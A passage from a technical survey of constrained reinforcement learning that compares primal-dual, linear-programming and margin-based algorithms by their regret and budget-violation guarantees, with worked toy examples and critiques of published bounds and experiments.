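*DOPE* reports simulations of three problems, each averaged over 20 runs. The first is Example B. The costly action is described as having an "objective cost" equal to the number of the state, which the agent should minimize, but this number must be a reward. If it were a cost, the free action would be better for both the objective and the budget, so the budget would never matter. In the second, a base station sends video to a device over ten steps. It should keep the device's buffer from running empty and may use its fast service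 for at most five of the ten steps on average. The third is a week of inventory control under a cost limit.

DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within budget throughout. An optimistic method from Efroni and colleagues had lower regret than either but exceeded the budget substantially. DOPE's regret grew linearly during its opening phase and then at the expected square-root rate. OptPess-LP played its baseline for so long that its regret was still growing linearly at the end of the streaming and inventory runs. The calculation for example B, with 140,000 baseline episodes against a few thousand, suggests that this happened because OptPess-LP's bonus is wide and its test requires twice the necessary slack.

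Two details limit how well these results apply in practice. First, the baselines came from solving each problem with its true transitions and a much smaller budget, which a real agent could not do. That budget was 20% of the original according to the main text, but 10% for the first two problems according to the appendix. Second, *DOPE* takes the length of its opening phase from a proposition that gives only an order of growth, so the number of episodes it actually used must depend on a chosen constant. The choice of baseline seems to matter less, since less conservative baselines lowered the regret only a little.

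Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on their 30-step problem, averaging five runs of 200,000 episodes. Neither exceeded the budget, and DOPE+ had lower regret. These results are for a smaller bonus than the printed one.

*DOPE* notes that its method limits only expected cost, so it does not guarantee that individual episodes stay within budget, and that even rare bad states could be unacceptable in a system such as a power grid. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require the realized cost to stay below the limit with a chosen probability in each round.

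### A linear program has no running multiplier

These algorithms often appear alongside primal-dual methods, but they do not adjust a multiplier for the budget constraint from one episode to the next. Solving a linear program does produce such a multiplier. In example A, with a cost bonus of 0.3 and the matching reward bonus, it is 1.28 / 0.8 = 1.6. But the solver computes it from scratch in each episode, and the agent does not use it afterward, so overspending or underspending in past episodes does not itself change the multiplier.

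Could a primal-dual loop replace the program? Suppose that before each episode the agent runs J rounds of the two-line recipe entirely inside its estimated model, without acting in the world. Write C⁺(π) for C(π; c⁺, P̂). Round j finds the best policy π_j at the price λ_j, then raises the price by η(C⁺(π_j) − τ), with a floor at zero. If the price starts at zero, adding up the updates gives

(1/J) Σ_j C⁺(π_j) − τ ≤ λ_{J+1} / (ηJ).

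The dual variable stays bounded. Once it exceeds the largest predicted reward divided by the baseline's slack under the upper-confidence costs, the best policy for that value has a cost below the budget, so the dual variable falls. Because of this bound, the right-hand side shrinks as J grows.

At the start of the episode, the agent draws one of the J policies at random. Because the upper bound holds for every policy, the true expected cost, averaged over the draw, is at most τ plus this small excess. Playing only the last policy would not work, because in example A the best policy for almost any value of the multiplier is entirely risky or entirely safe.

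The agent can remove the excess by subtracting it from the budget used inside the loop. In example A with a cost bonus of 0.3, no reward inflation, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the excess is at most 0.011. Lowering the budget inside the loop to 0.239 offsets this excess and reduces the risky share from 0.3125 to about 0.30. Alternatively, the agent can compute the upper-confidence cost of the average policy and shift probability to the baseline until that cost is within budget. This makes the episode safe even if the loop has not converged, provided that the baseline's own upper-confidence cost is within budget.

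The drawback is that the simple loop needs about K rounds in each of K episodes to keep regret at order √K. This is because, with J rounds and a step size proportional to 1/√J, both the cost above the budget and the lost reward shrink like 1/√J. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses policies that only approximately solve each episode's estimated problem, and it tightens the budget when the result must be strictly feasible.

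Taking a single multiplier step per episode removes the guarantee. The agent plays the best policy for the current multiplier, and the true cost is still at most C⁺(π_k), but C⁺(π_k) can now exceed τ, which the linear program's constraint prevented. In example A, with the cost bonus still at 0.3, the multiplier starting at zero and a step size of 1, the agent takes the risky action in the first two episodes, switches to the safe one when the multiplier reaches 1.1, and returns to the risky one when it drops to 0.85. Over 1,000 episodes it takes the risky action 314 times, each time at twice the budget, so the bonus makes it cautious only on average. Its average reward is about 0.45 and its average cost about 0.16, almost the same as the linear program achieves without exceeding the budget in any episode.

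Applying the earlier check to each proposed policy would restore safety, but the safety would then come from the check and the baseline, not the multiplier. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested methods that put a running weight on cost and had no such check, using ten simulated runs each of a quadrotor problem and a building problem. As expected, these methods exceeded the budget at first, because the weight started at zero. Later, their policies exceeded it about four times as often as the paper's own method in the quadrotor problem and nine times as often in the building problem.

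Tightening the budget inside the multiplier update can greatly reduce such violations. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a margin that shrinks over time and proves that hard violation grows at most polylogarithmically with the number of episodes T. Some episodes may still exceed the budget, and the regret bound grows like T^(5/6), compared with √T for the linear programs.

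## Adding a margin to the multiplier update

A margin makes a multiplier algorithm conservative on average, though not in every episode. Summing the multiplier updates shows how large the margin has to be.

### The accounting identity

Let Ĉ_k be the cost estimate that the algorithm uses in its multiplier update in episode k. With step size η and margin ε_k, the update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (Ĉ_k + ε_k − τ)).

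The floor at zero can only raise the result. Adding up K updates from λ_1 = 0, as for the planning loop inside the agent's model, and dividing by η therefore gives

Σ_k (Ĉ_k − τ) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η − Σ_k ε_k.

The estimated excess cost is at most the final multiplier over the step size, less the margins. Adding the estimation errors to both sides gives the true cumulative violation:

Σ_k [C(π_k) − τ] ≤ Σ_k [C(π_k) − Ĉ_k] + λ_{K+1}/η − Σ_k ε_k.

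This holds for any policies and any estimates, and it holds with equality if the multiplier never reaches the floor. In the run of example A without a margin, seven risky episodes each exceeded the budget by 0.25, and the multiplier was 1.75 afterwards.

With a constant margin of 0.05, known costs and η = 1 in example A, a risky episode raises the multiplier by 0.30 and a safe one lowers it by 0.20. The agent takes the risky action in the first six episodes, and after that the multiplier never exceeds 1.9. The total violation after K episodes is therefore at most 1.9 − 0.05K, which is zero or less from the 38th episode on. In the long run the agent takes the risky action 40% of the time, for an average cost of 0.20 and an average reward of 0.52 instead of 0.6. Each risky episode still has a cost of twice the budget, but the signed sum does not show this, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained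 MDPs* (2024) also points out.

### Why optimistic costs leave a violation of order √K

Efroni et al. and Ding et al. use no margin, so the identity keeps the estimation error and the multiplier term, both of which grow like √K.

The estimation error comes from planning with optimistic costs, which are too low by at most about two bonuses per step. A bonus shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, and 1/√n summed over N visits is at most 2√N. Each step of the episode has K visits split among SA state-action pairs, so its sum is at most 2√(SAK). Multiplying by the H steps and the bonus coefficient of about HS gives a total of order H²√(S³AK), ignoring logarithms.

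The multiplier term depends on the step size. Suppose π_k maximizes R⁺(π) − λ_k C⁻(π), where R⁺ and C⁻ are the optimistic reward and cost, and the update uses Ĉ_k = C⁻(π_k). The best policy π⋆ was also available to the planner, with an optimistic reward of at least R(π⋆) and an optimistic cost of at most τ. Hence

R(π⋆) − R⁺(π_k) ≤ λ_k (τ − Ĉ_k).

Squaring the update without a margin gives λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k(Ĉ_k − τ) + η²H². Solving for λ_k(τ − Ĉ_k) and summing over episodes, the squares of the multiplier cancel in pairs, leaving

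Σ_k [R(π⋆) − R⁺(π_k)] ≤ ηH²K/2.

Increasing the step size η loosens the bound on lost reward but tightens the bound on violation, whose multiplier term is λ_{K+1}/η. If the multiplier has an upper bound independent of K, a step size proportional to 1/√K makes both this term and the step-size term in the reward bound grow like √K.

With a cap, as in the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, the identity breaks down, since an update at the cap raises the multiplier by less than the identity requires. The usual proof instead compares the running multiplier with a fixed value λ between zero and the cap. For every such λ, the same algebra gives

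Σ_k [R(π⋆) − R⁺(π_k)] + λ Σ_k (Ĉ_k − τ) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2.

Exceeding the budget can earn extra reward, so the first sum may be negative, but strong duality limits the extra reward to λ⋆ per unit of excess cost. Setting λ to the cap then bounds (cap − λ⋆) times the total violation by terms of order √K. A cap of 2H/ξ works because λ⋆ is at most H/ξ, so cap − λ⋆ is at least H/ξ.

Liu and colleagues give violation bounds of order H²√(S³AK) for the multiplier methods of Efroni and colleagues and H³√(S²AK) for a finite-state version of Ding and colleagues' method. For Example B with 200,000 episodes, these come to about 118,000 and 410,000, or an average excess of 0.6 and 2.0 per episode on a budget of 3, before counting constants and logarithms. No policy in this problem can exceed the budget by more than 3 per episode.

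A margin ε of order 1/√K adds up to order √K over K episodes, enough to cancel both terms if its coefficient is large enough. Switching from any policy within budget to a strictly safe one with probability ε/ξ brings the expected cost to at most τ − ε and reduces the expected reward by at most εH/ξ. Over K episodes this loss is of order √K, as the regret already was, so the margin removes the growth of the violation without changing the order of the regret in K.

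### How OptPess-PrimalDual works

Liu and colleagues apply this idea in OptPess-PrimalDual. They adapt a margin previously used for constrained bandits, which are decision problems with one state and one step. The agent knows the slack ξ but does not know a safe policy. Each episode has four steps.

1. It forms an optimistic reward r̂ + (1 + HS)β and an optimistic cost ĉ − (1 + HS)β, with the same β as OptPess-LP.
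2. By backward induction, it finds the policy π_k that maximizes R⁺(π) − (λ_k/σ_k) C⁻(π), where σ_k = ξH√k.
3. It updates the multiplier to λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + Ĉ_k + ε_k − τ), where Ĉ_k is the optimistic cost of π_k, or zero if that is negative.
4. It plays π_k and records the results.

Dividing the multiplier by σ_k has the same effect as a step size that shrinks like 1/√k, and the agent does not have to set it based on the length of the run.

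All the pessimism is in the margin,

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) (L_k + 1) / √(k L_k), with L_k = ln(16S²AHk/δ).

This formula looks arbitrary until one integrates it. It is the derivative, with respect to k, of 10H²√(S³A k L_k). The margins up to episode K therefore add up to about

10H²√(S³A K L_K),

which has the same form as the estimation error. Liu and colleagues bound that error by 8H²√(S³A K L_K) plus a term that grows only polylogarithmically. The margins exceed the error by 2H²√(S³A K L_K), and this surplus has to cover the multiplier.

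### The drift argument

The algorithm does not cap the multiplier, but, as in the planning loop, a large multiplier makes the planner choose low-cost policies, which bring it down again. The proof uses this effect to bound the multiplier.

Let k₀ be the first episode from which the margin stays at or below half the slack, ξ/2. Consider an episode after k₀ and a strictly safe policy π̄ with C(π̄) = τ − ξ. The agent doesn't know π̄, but its planner searches all policies, so π_k scores at least as well as π̄. Multiplying the planner's objective by σ_k and rearranging gives

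λ_k C⁻(π_k) ≤ λ_k C⁻(π̄) + σ_k R⁺(π_k).

The optimistic cost of π̄ is at most its true cost, τ − ξ. Liu and colleagues bound R⁺(π_k) by 2H. With a margin of at most ξ/2,

λ_k (Ĉ_k + ε_k − τ) ≤ −(ξ/2) λ_k + 2σ_k H.

If the planned cost is below τ − ξ, the same inequality holds directly, without the comparison.

The left side is λ_k times the change in the multiplier. Squaring the update, as before, gives

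½λ_{k+1}² − ½λ_k² ≤ −(ξ/2) λ_k + 2σ_k H + H² + ε_k².

For a large λ_k the first term outweighs the rest. Define the threshold

φ_k = 4(2σ_k H + H² + ε_k²) / ξ.

Whenever λ_k ≥ φ_k, the right side is at most −(ξ/4)λ_k, and dividing by λ_k shows that the multiplier falls by at least ξ/4. One update can raise it by at most H. So the multiplier cannot exceed φ_k + H, except while it is still falling from its level at episode k₀.

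Liu and colleagues derive this bound from a general lemma about random processes with a downward drift, which adds a further constant to it. Since the update depends only on data from earlier episodes, a short induction on k gives the bound without the lemma.

The proof has a small gap at the bound R⁺(π_k) ≤ 2H. It treats the shortfall of the optimistic cost as equal to the excess of the optimistic reward, but these can differ by up to two noise bonuses because the errors in ĉ and r̂ are separate. Allowing for this difference raises the bound from 2H to at most 2.5H when there are at least two states and two steps, and the rest of the argument still holds.

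Because σ_k = ξH√k, the slack ξ cancels in the leading part of φ_k, which is 8σ_kH/ξ = 8H²√k. This choice of σ_k therefore keeps the multiplier's growth at the same √k rate as the margins.

### Putting the terms together

Insert the three bounds into the accounting identity with η = 1. The total violation after K episodes is at most

8H²√(S³A K L_K) + 8H²√K − 10H²√(S³A K L_K),

plus constants and polylogarithmic terms. The parts that grow like √K add up to

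−(2√(S³A L_K) − 8) H²√K.

The bracket is positive as soon as S³A L_K exceeds 16, which any problem with at least two states and two actions satisfies. It stays positive if the 8 becomes 10, as the repair above requires. The sum eventually falls without limit, so its largest value over all K is finite. Liu and colleagues state the result as a violation of order

k₀(H − τ) + H²√(S³A k₀), where k₀ is of order H⁴S³A/ξ²,

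up to logarithms. The length of the run does not appear.

The regret is of order (H³/ξ)√(S³AK), the same as for OptPess-LP, plus a term that does not grow like √K. Most of the regret comes from the margins, which contribute H/ξ times their sum by the mixing argument. OptPess-PrimalDual does not guarantee safety in the early episodes, but it needs only the slack and one pass of backward induction per episode, while OptPess-LP needs a known safe policy and a linear program.

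### What "bounded" promises in example B

In example B, with δ = 0.01, the margin is

ε_k = 1,323 (L_k + 1) / √(k L_k), with L_k = ln(172,800 k).

The margin is larger than 3, the whole budget, until about 5.8 × 10⁶ episodes, so no policy could satisfy the tightened constraint before then. It falls to 1.5, half the slack, at k₀ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁷ episodes.

The multiplier rises in each of those early episodes. The estimated cost is never negative, so each update adds at least ε_k − 3, even if the agent incurs no cost. Summing these amounts gives a lower bound on the weight λ_k/σ_k that the planner puts on cost.

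| Episode | Margin ε_k | Weight on cost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15.2 | 650 |
| 1 million | 7.0 | 580 |
| 5.8 million | 3.0 | 370 |
| 15 million | 1.9 | 140 |
| 24 million | 1.5 | 0 |

The optimal multiplier in example B is at most 2, but the planner's weight stays above 2 for the first 22 million episodes. At episode 200,000, where the experiments on this problem in *DOPE* end, the drift inequality limits the optimistic cost of the chosen policy to about 0.02 out of a budget of 3. The agent then chooses policies almost entirely to minimize cost.

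The theorem's bound on violation is just as loose. Its first term, k₀(H − τ), is about 73 million units of excess cost. An agent that incurred the highest possible cost at every step would exceed the budget by 3 per episode and would need 24 million episodes to reach that total, so the bound doesn't restrict the agent's behavior in any shorter run.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof, which allows for a planned cost of H in every episode before k₀, even though the weights in the table rule that out. Replacing that term would still leave the guarantee vacuous at practical lengths, because the bound on the estimation error alone is about 4.7 million after 200,000 episodes, and no agent could accumulate more than 600,000 by then.

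"Bounded" therefore describes the long run, in which the average excess per episode shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K. To make the mechanism work within a practical number of episodes, a designer has to shrink the coefficient of the margin. By the identity, this works only if the margins add up to more than the actual estimation error plus the final multiplier. The algorithm observes the multiplier but not the estimation error.

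### Triple-Q

OptPess-PrimalDual keeps an estimate of every transition probability and plans again in each episode. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid both. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, keeps two tables of action values, one for future reward and one for future utility, along with a single number Z. They call Z a virtual queue, a term from the study of communication networks. For a cost budget, the update is

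Z ← max(0, Z + C̄ + ε − τ),

where C̄ is the average estimated cost per episode since the last update. In the queue picture, cost and margin arrive as jobs, the budget clears them, and Z is the backlog. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest combined value, which is the reward value plus Z/K^0.2 times the utility value.

The agent learns its tables by trial, and their correct values depend on Z because Z influences which actions the agent takes. If Z changed in every episode, the correct values would shift too quickly for the agent to learn them, but if Z changed too rarely, the weight on cost would adjust too slowly. Triple-Q divides the run into frames of K^0.6 episodes and updates Z once per frame. A run of 200,000 episodes has about 130 frames of about 1,500 episodes each.

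Three details keep the tables usable from one frame to the next.

- At the start of each frame the agent resets its visit counts, so that its learning rates rise again and it can adapt to the new weight.
- It also adds a fixed amount to the reward table. A change in Z could otherwise push the combined value below that of the best policy, and the amount equals the largest drop that such a change could cause.
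- It updates each table towards the value of the action it actually took. The usual rule takes the highest value in the table, but the action with the highest combined value need not be the best for reward or for utility alone.

The estimates in both tables are optimistic, as in OptPess-PrimalDual, and the only pessimism is the margin

ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³) / K^0.2, with ι = 128 ln(√(2SAH) K).

The bound on the queue Z again comes from its drift, but here the change in Z is random because it depends on what happens during the frame. When Z is above a threshold of order K^0.2/ξ, it falls by at least ξ/4 per frame on average. No single frame changes it by more than a fixed amount v. Z can still rise by chance for many frames in a row, so the proof uses the average of e^{rZ} for a small constant r. This average stays bounded because long runs of rises are exponentially unlikely, and the bound limits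 both the expected queue length and the probability that the queue becomes very long.

The regret grows like K^0.8, faster than the √K of algorithms that estimate transitions. This exponent comes from balancing several errors. The margin lowers reward in proportion to Kε, which is of order K^0.8. Learning errors in the tables add up to K^0.8 over all frames. The queue's lag behind its ideal value adds K/K^0.2, again K^0.8. On the violation side, the accounting identity multiplies the final queue by the frame length, giving K^0.6 × K^0.2 = K^0.8. Shorter frames would reduce this term but increase the learning errors. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a better exponent is possible for methods that do not estimate transitions.

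### What "zero for large K" promises

The theorem for Triple-Q requires

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³) / ξ)⁵,

so that the margin is at most half the slack. Since ι grows with K, the condition has to be solved numerically. Example B needs about 3 × 10⁴⁸ episodes. The fifth power makes the condition very sensitive to the slack, and halving ξ raises the threshold more than thirtyfold. Zero violation also requires K ≥ e^{1/ξ}, which is trivial here but demands 10⁴³ episodes if the slack is 0.01.

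Above the threshold, the total violation at the end of the run is zero or less, both in expectation and with probability close to 1. This total is again the signed sum. The guarantee holds only at the planned end of the run, because the margin, the frame length and the learning rates all depend on K. An agent that stops early may have a positive total. Below the threshold, the theorem gives no bound on regret or violation.

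With the printed constants, the margin for a run of 200,000 episodes in example B would be about 29 million, while the cost of an episode is at most 6. The first update of the queue would raise the weight on cost to about 2.5 million, and reward would no longer affect the policy.

Wei and colleagues nevertheless report good results. In a grid world where the agent may hit obstacles six times per episode on average, Triple-Q found a good policy within the budget after about 20,000 episodes, averaged over five trials. A version with neural networks learned a safe policy for a simulated robot among hazards in 0.45 million steps, while an earlier method, WCSAC, needed 4.5 million. The robot experiment updated the queue every three episodes. The printed margin would also have outweighed the reward in a grid world of any size, so that experiment must have used a smaller margin too. The results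 support the design, in which a slowly updated multiplier with a margin sets the balance between two value tables, but do not test the theorem.

### Random models and uncertain budgets

Safe PSRL, which Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo proposed in 2023, replaces bonuses with random draws. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible transition models, draws one model from it and plans as if that model were true. A shrinking margin in the multiplier update again makes the algorithm cautious. The total violation stays bounded, and the regret, averaged over a prior distribution of problems, is of order H^2.5 √(S²AK). A bound on this average is a weaker guarantee than a bound for each problem separately.

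SPOT, a 2025 algorithm, handles the case where the agent does not know the budget and must estimate it from samples. A cautious agent can then use the lower end of the budget's confidence interval. In the accounting identity, the width of that interval acts as a margin that shrinks as samples accumulate. SPOT's regret and violation bounds are both of order √K, like those of Efroni and colleagues, whereas OptPess-PrimalDual keeps violation bounded.

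### Tightening the budget for the final policy

Often the purpose of training is to find one good policy, and violations along the way matter less. A signed sum is then a more useful guarantee. Suppose the agent stores all K policies and, after training, picks one at random at the start of each episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of C(π_k), so the mixture is within budget if the cumulative violation is zero or less. Safe episodes can acceptably offset unsafe ones here because the mixture randomizes between their policies. Wei and colleagues propose this construction for Triple-Q. Since storing every policy takes a lot of memory, they also suggest freezing the two tables after training and updating only the queue, which performed about as well in the grid world.

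Bai and colleagues showed in 2022 that a conservative primal-dual method can use on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a policy with zero constraint violation and a reward within ε of the best. They tighten the constraint by a small constant, as above.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives a sharper count for an agent that learns only by playing episodes and already knows the reward and cost functions. It pairs an optimistic cost with a budget reduced by a fixed margin Δ. In each episode the agent plans with an inner loop of multiplier updates, then plays the mixture of the resulting policies. After K episodes it returns the mixture of all the policies it played. Apart from the error of the inner loop, the total violation is at most of order

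√(SAH³K) − KΔ.

The first term is the estimation error, and the second is the sum of the margins. The total is zero or less once K reaches SAH³/Δ². The margin also costs reward, at most ΔH/ξ per episode, and setting Δ = ξε/(2H) limits this loss to ε/2. Substituting this Δ gives

K of order SAH⁵ / (ε²ξ²).

This matches a known lower bound for learners that can sample any state and action at will, so no method for strictly feasible policies can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

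If the returned policy may exceed the budget by ε, the algorithm raises the budget by ε/2 instead of lowering it and needs SAH³/ε² episodes, as many as a problem without constraints. Strict feasibility multiplies this number by (H/ξ)². In example B with ε = 0.1, the strict version's margin is 0.025. If we leave out the constants and logarithms of the estimation error, the strict version takes about 2.1 million episodes and the relaxed version about 520,000. The true numbers are much larger, since the main coefficient in the printed bonus is about 51.

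The sharper dependence on S and H comes from limiting how the estimates can depend on each other. A policy that the agent computes from its transition estimates depends on their errors, which led to an extra factor of √S in earlier proofs. The algorithm updates its estimates only when the visit count of some state-action pair doubles, and it rounds the multiplier to a finite grid. Both steps limit the number of cases that the proof must cover.

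The doubling rule also saves computation. The inner loop takes on the order of H⁶/(ξ⁴ε²) updates, or 57,600 in this example. The agent only has to rerun it when the model changes, which happens at most 756 times in 2.1 million episodes. Otherwise it can reuse the previous result.

The zero-violation result applies only to the returned mixture. Early in training the bonuses are much larger than 0.025, so a policy that meets the reduced budget under optimistic costs can far exceed the real budget. Later episodes stay under the budget and offset these violations in the average.

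## Why the multiplier swings and what that hides

A signed violation of zero or less does not limit how far any single policy in the run exceeds the constraint. Safe episodes still offset unsafe ones even when the agent knows every reward and cost exactly, so estimation error is not the cause.

### Example A with known costs

Suppose the agent plays the better action at the current multiplier λ and updates λ with a step size of 0.1. The risky action is better when λ is below 1.6. A risky episode exceeds the budget by 0.25, which raises λ by 0.025, and a safe episode lowers λ by the same amount.

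If the multiplier starts at zero, the agent takes the risky action 64 times in a row, which raises the multiplier to 1.6. If ties go to the safe action, the agent then alternates forever between the safe action at 1.6 and the risky action at 1.575. After 1,000 episodes it has taken the risky action 532 times. The signed violation is 16, which it reached in episode 64 and never exceeds. The hard violation is 133 and grows by an average of 0.125 per episode. If the multiplier had started at 1.6, the signed violation would be exactly zero after every second episode, even though half of all episodes would be over budget.

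The multiplier has found the right price, but at no price does a greedy planner choose the even split.

With a margin of 0.1 added to the update, a risky episode raises the multiplier by 0.035 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015, so in the long run the agent takes the risky action 30% of the time. The signed violation is negative from about the 160th episode and falls by 0.1 per episode after that. Hard violation still grows by 0.075 per episode because each risky episode costs 0.5, as before. A margin of m leaves a risky share of 0.5 − 2m, which reaches zero only when m is 0.25, the whole budget. At that margin, the reward has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2. A bonus of b on the risky action's cost leaves a risky share of 0.25/(0.5 + b), which is above zero for any finite b.

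I think the swings don't matter in this one-step example. The best policy also takes the risky action in half of all episodes, by tossing a coin, so the realized costs look much the same. This argument fails once the swings are long.

### Swings that last hundreds of episodes

Many multiplier methods change the policy gradually, with the multiplicative update that Efroni and colleagues use. Let p be the probability of the risky action in example A and let x = ln(p/(1 − p)). The updates are then

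x ← x + η(0.8 − 0.5λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.5p − 0.25)).

While the price is too low, p rises. Once p is above one half the price rises too, but p keeps growing until the price passes 1.6, and by then p is far too high. For small step sizes the quantity

½ ln cosh(x/2) + ¼(λ − 1.6)²

stays constant, as differentiating it along the updates confirms. The policy and the price therefore circle the solution without getting closer to it. From an even split and a multiplier of zero, the multiplier swings between 0 and 3.2 and the risky share between about 2% and 98%. A full swing takes about 335 episodes at a step size of 0.1 and about 3,350 at 0.01. The agent is over budget for half of each swing, or roughly 170 episodes in a row at the larger step size.

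The simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* show the same behavior on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. A larger learning rate made the plain method swing faster, and no learning rate made the swings smaller. The swings occur only when reward and cost conflict, so the simulations use a constraint that runs against the reward. If reward and cost had been drawn independently, an agent could have satisfied the constraint while giving up almost no reward.

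Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on the harm. Under a monthly fuel allowance, using less in other weeks can make up for one week of overuse. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* gives automated anesthesia as a case where offsetting does not work, since a few severe excesses may do irreversible damage.

### Damping the swings

The remedy in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* is to add κ times (the policy's entropy plus λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where κ is a small positive weight. Entropy measures how random the policy is, so the first term rewards mixing. The second discourages a large multiplier. In example A both updates gain a shrinking factor:

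x ← (1 − ηκ)x + η(0.8 − 0.5λ)

λ ← max(0, (1 − ηκ)λ + η(0.5p − 0.25)).

With κ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, small swings halve about every 1,000 episodes, and the policy settles at a cost above the budget. The multiplier stops moving only when 0.5p − 0.25 = κλ, so the final cost exceeds the budget by κλ. Here the final risky share is 0.532 and the cost is 0.266. With κ = 0.1, the swings halve about every 70 episodes, but the final cost is 0.386.

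For a proof to work, κ therefore has to shrink as the run gets longer, which weakens the damping. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* sets κ to K^(−1/7) and the step size to order K^(−5/7), and caps the multiplier at K^(1/14) times H/ξ. Hard violation and a version of regret that counts only shortfalls in reward then both grow at most like K^(13/14). This was the first multiplier method with a proof that hard violation grows more slowly than K. Its cost estimates are optimistic, and setting the step size and the cap requires knowing the slack.

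Ignoring constants, the bound on the average excess per episode falls to a tenth only after 10¹⁴ episodes. Tightening the budget by an amount of order K^(−1/28) gives strict safety in most episodes, but only in the limit of large K. At 200,000 episodes, again ignoring constants, the bound allows 65% of episodes to be unsafe. The experiments used hand-tuned parameters because the theoretical ones took many episodes to show any benefit.

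Once the swings die down, a margin becomes useful in a way it was not before. With κ = 0.01 in example A, the settled policy is 0.016 over budget. A margin of 0.02 moves the risky share to 0.492 and the cost to 0.246, for a reward of 0.594 out of a possible 0.6. The algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* is built on this combination, again with optimistic costs and a multiplier cap that depends on the slack. Its proof bounds the excess in episode t by

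[ distance to the settled policy + (4H/ξ) κ_t − ε_t ]₊,

where [z]₊ is z or zero, whichever is larger. OptPess-PrimalDual needs its margins to cover the errors only in total, whereas here the margin has to cover them in every late episode. The schedule makes κ_t and ε_t shrink like t^(−1/6), and the distance shrinks at least as fast up to logarithms. From some episode on the bracket is zero, which is why hard violation barely grows.

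The drawback is that the margin takes a million times as many episodes to fall tenfold, which leads to the regret of order T^(5/6). In the experiments, which used 20 states, the margin was multiplied by 10⁻⁵ to speed up learning. Removing the regularization brought the severe swings back. I read this more as evidence that the regularization damps the swings than as evidence for the margin as published.

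### Searching for the multiplier inside each episode

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, replace the slowly moving multiplier with a search within each episode. They start the multiplier at zero and raise it in small steps, computing a policy from optimistic value estimates at each step. The search stops as soon as the policy's optimistic cost fits the budget or the multiplier reaches a cap of √K. The agent acts only after the search stops.

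A greedy planner would spoil this, because in example A it switches to always safe at the first multiplier that passes. The search therefore uses softmax policies, which give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its value. With the published softmax parameter for 200,000 episodes and multiplier steps of 0.001, the search in example A stops at a risky share between 0.49 and 0.50 in every episode.

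The proof splits the excess of each episode into two parts:

[C(π_k) − τ]₊ ≤ [C(π_k) − Ĉ_k]₊ + [Ĉ_k − τ]₊,

where Ĉ_k is the optimistic cost. The first part is estimation error, which adds up to order √K. The second is zero whenever the search ends before the cap. If it ends at the cap, the planner preferred π_k to the best policy π⋆ even at a price of √K. Apart from a small softmax error this gives

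√K (Ĉ_k − τ) ≤ R⁺(π_k) − R(π⋆) ≤ H,

where R⁺ is the optimistic reward. The excess is then at most H/√K, or H√K over the whole run. No step uses a strictly safe policy, so the result holds without Slater's condition.

Ghosh and colleagues study problems whose rewards, utilities and transitions are linear in d known features, a class that includes problems with finitely many states. Regret and hard violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K).

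The weak point is computation. To get close enough to the budget, the proof increases the multiplier in steps of order K^(−1.5H), ignoring factors that depend on d and the number of actions. In example B, that would mean trying more than 10⁵⁰ values in one episode. Bisection would need fewer than 200, but it requires the estimated cost to fall steadily as the multiplier rises, and nothing guarantees this for softmax policies over several steps.

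The hard-violation version of Zhou and colleagues' algorithm keeps the search but changes the stopping test. It still plans with optimistic estimates, but a candidate policy passes only if its upper-confidence cost is within budget, so any policy that passes is truly within budget with high probability. If none passes before a cap of K^(1/4), the agent has no baseline to fall back on and plays the last candidate, safe or not. The pessimistic test therefore does not bring zero violation. For the returned policies, hard violation is of order √K, no better than with the optimistic test, and the regret bound worsens to K^(3/4). The theorem also assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and that the planner's scores have a positive gap.

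### A multiplier with two values

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest rule. After each episode, the rule sets the multiplier to zero if the policy's optimistic cost estimate was within budget, and to (H + 1)/ξ if it was not. A learning method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes then uses that multiplier to update the policy gradually.

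This works because the higher value is above H/ξ, the bound on the best multiplier, so exceeding the budget never pays. For every policy,

R(π) − ((H + 1)/ξ) [C(π) − τ]₊ ≤ R(π⋆).

With exact costs, the penalized reward of each episode therefore never exceeds R(π⋆). The shortfalls are all nonnegative, so they cannot cancel, and a bound on their sum also bounds each one. Because the penalty coefficient includes an extra 1/ξ, this also gives a bound on hard violation. Estimation errors add terms of order √K, so hard violation and the regret that counts only shortfalls are both of order √K. The violation bound does not depend on the slack.

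In example A the higher price is 2/0.25 = 8. With the gradual update from before, η = 0.1 and an even starting split, x rises by 0.08 after an episode within budget and falls by 0.32 after one over budget. The run settles into a cycle of five episodes, one of which is over budget, with a cost of 0.26 against a budget of 0.25. Hard violation grows by 0.002 per episode, compared with 0.125 for the greedy agent. A step size of 0.01 reduces the excess in the over-budget episode from 0.01 to 0.001, so a smaller step makes the swings smaller here, unlike with the ordinary multiplier. The gradual policy is essential, because a greedy planner given the prices 0 and 8 would go back to alternating.

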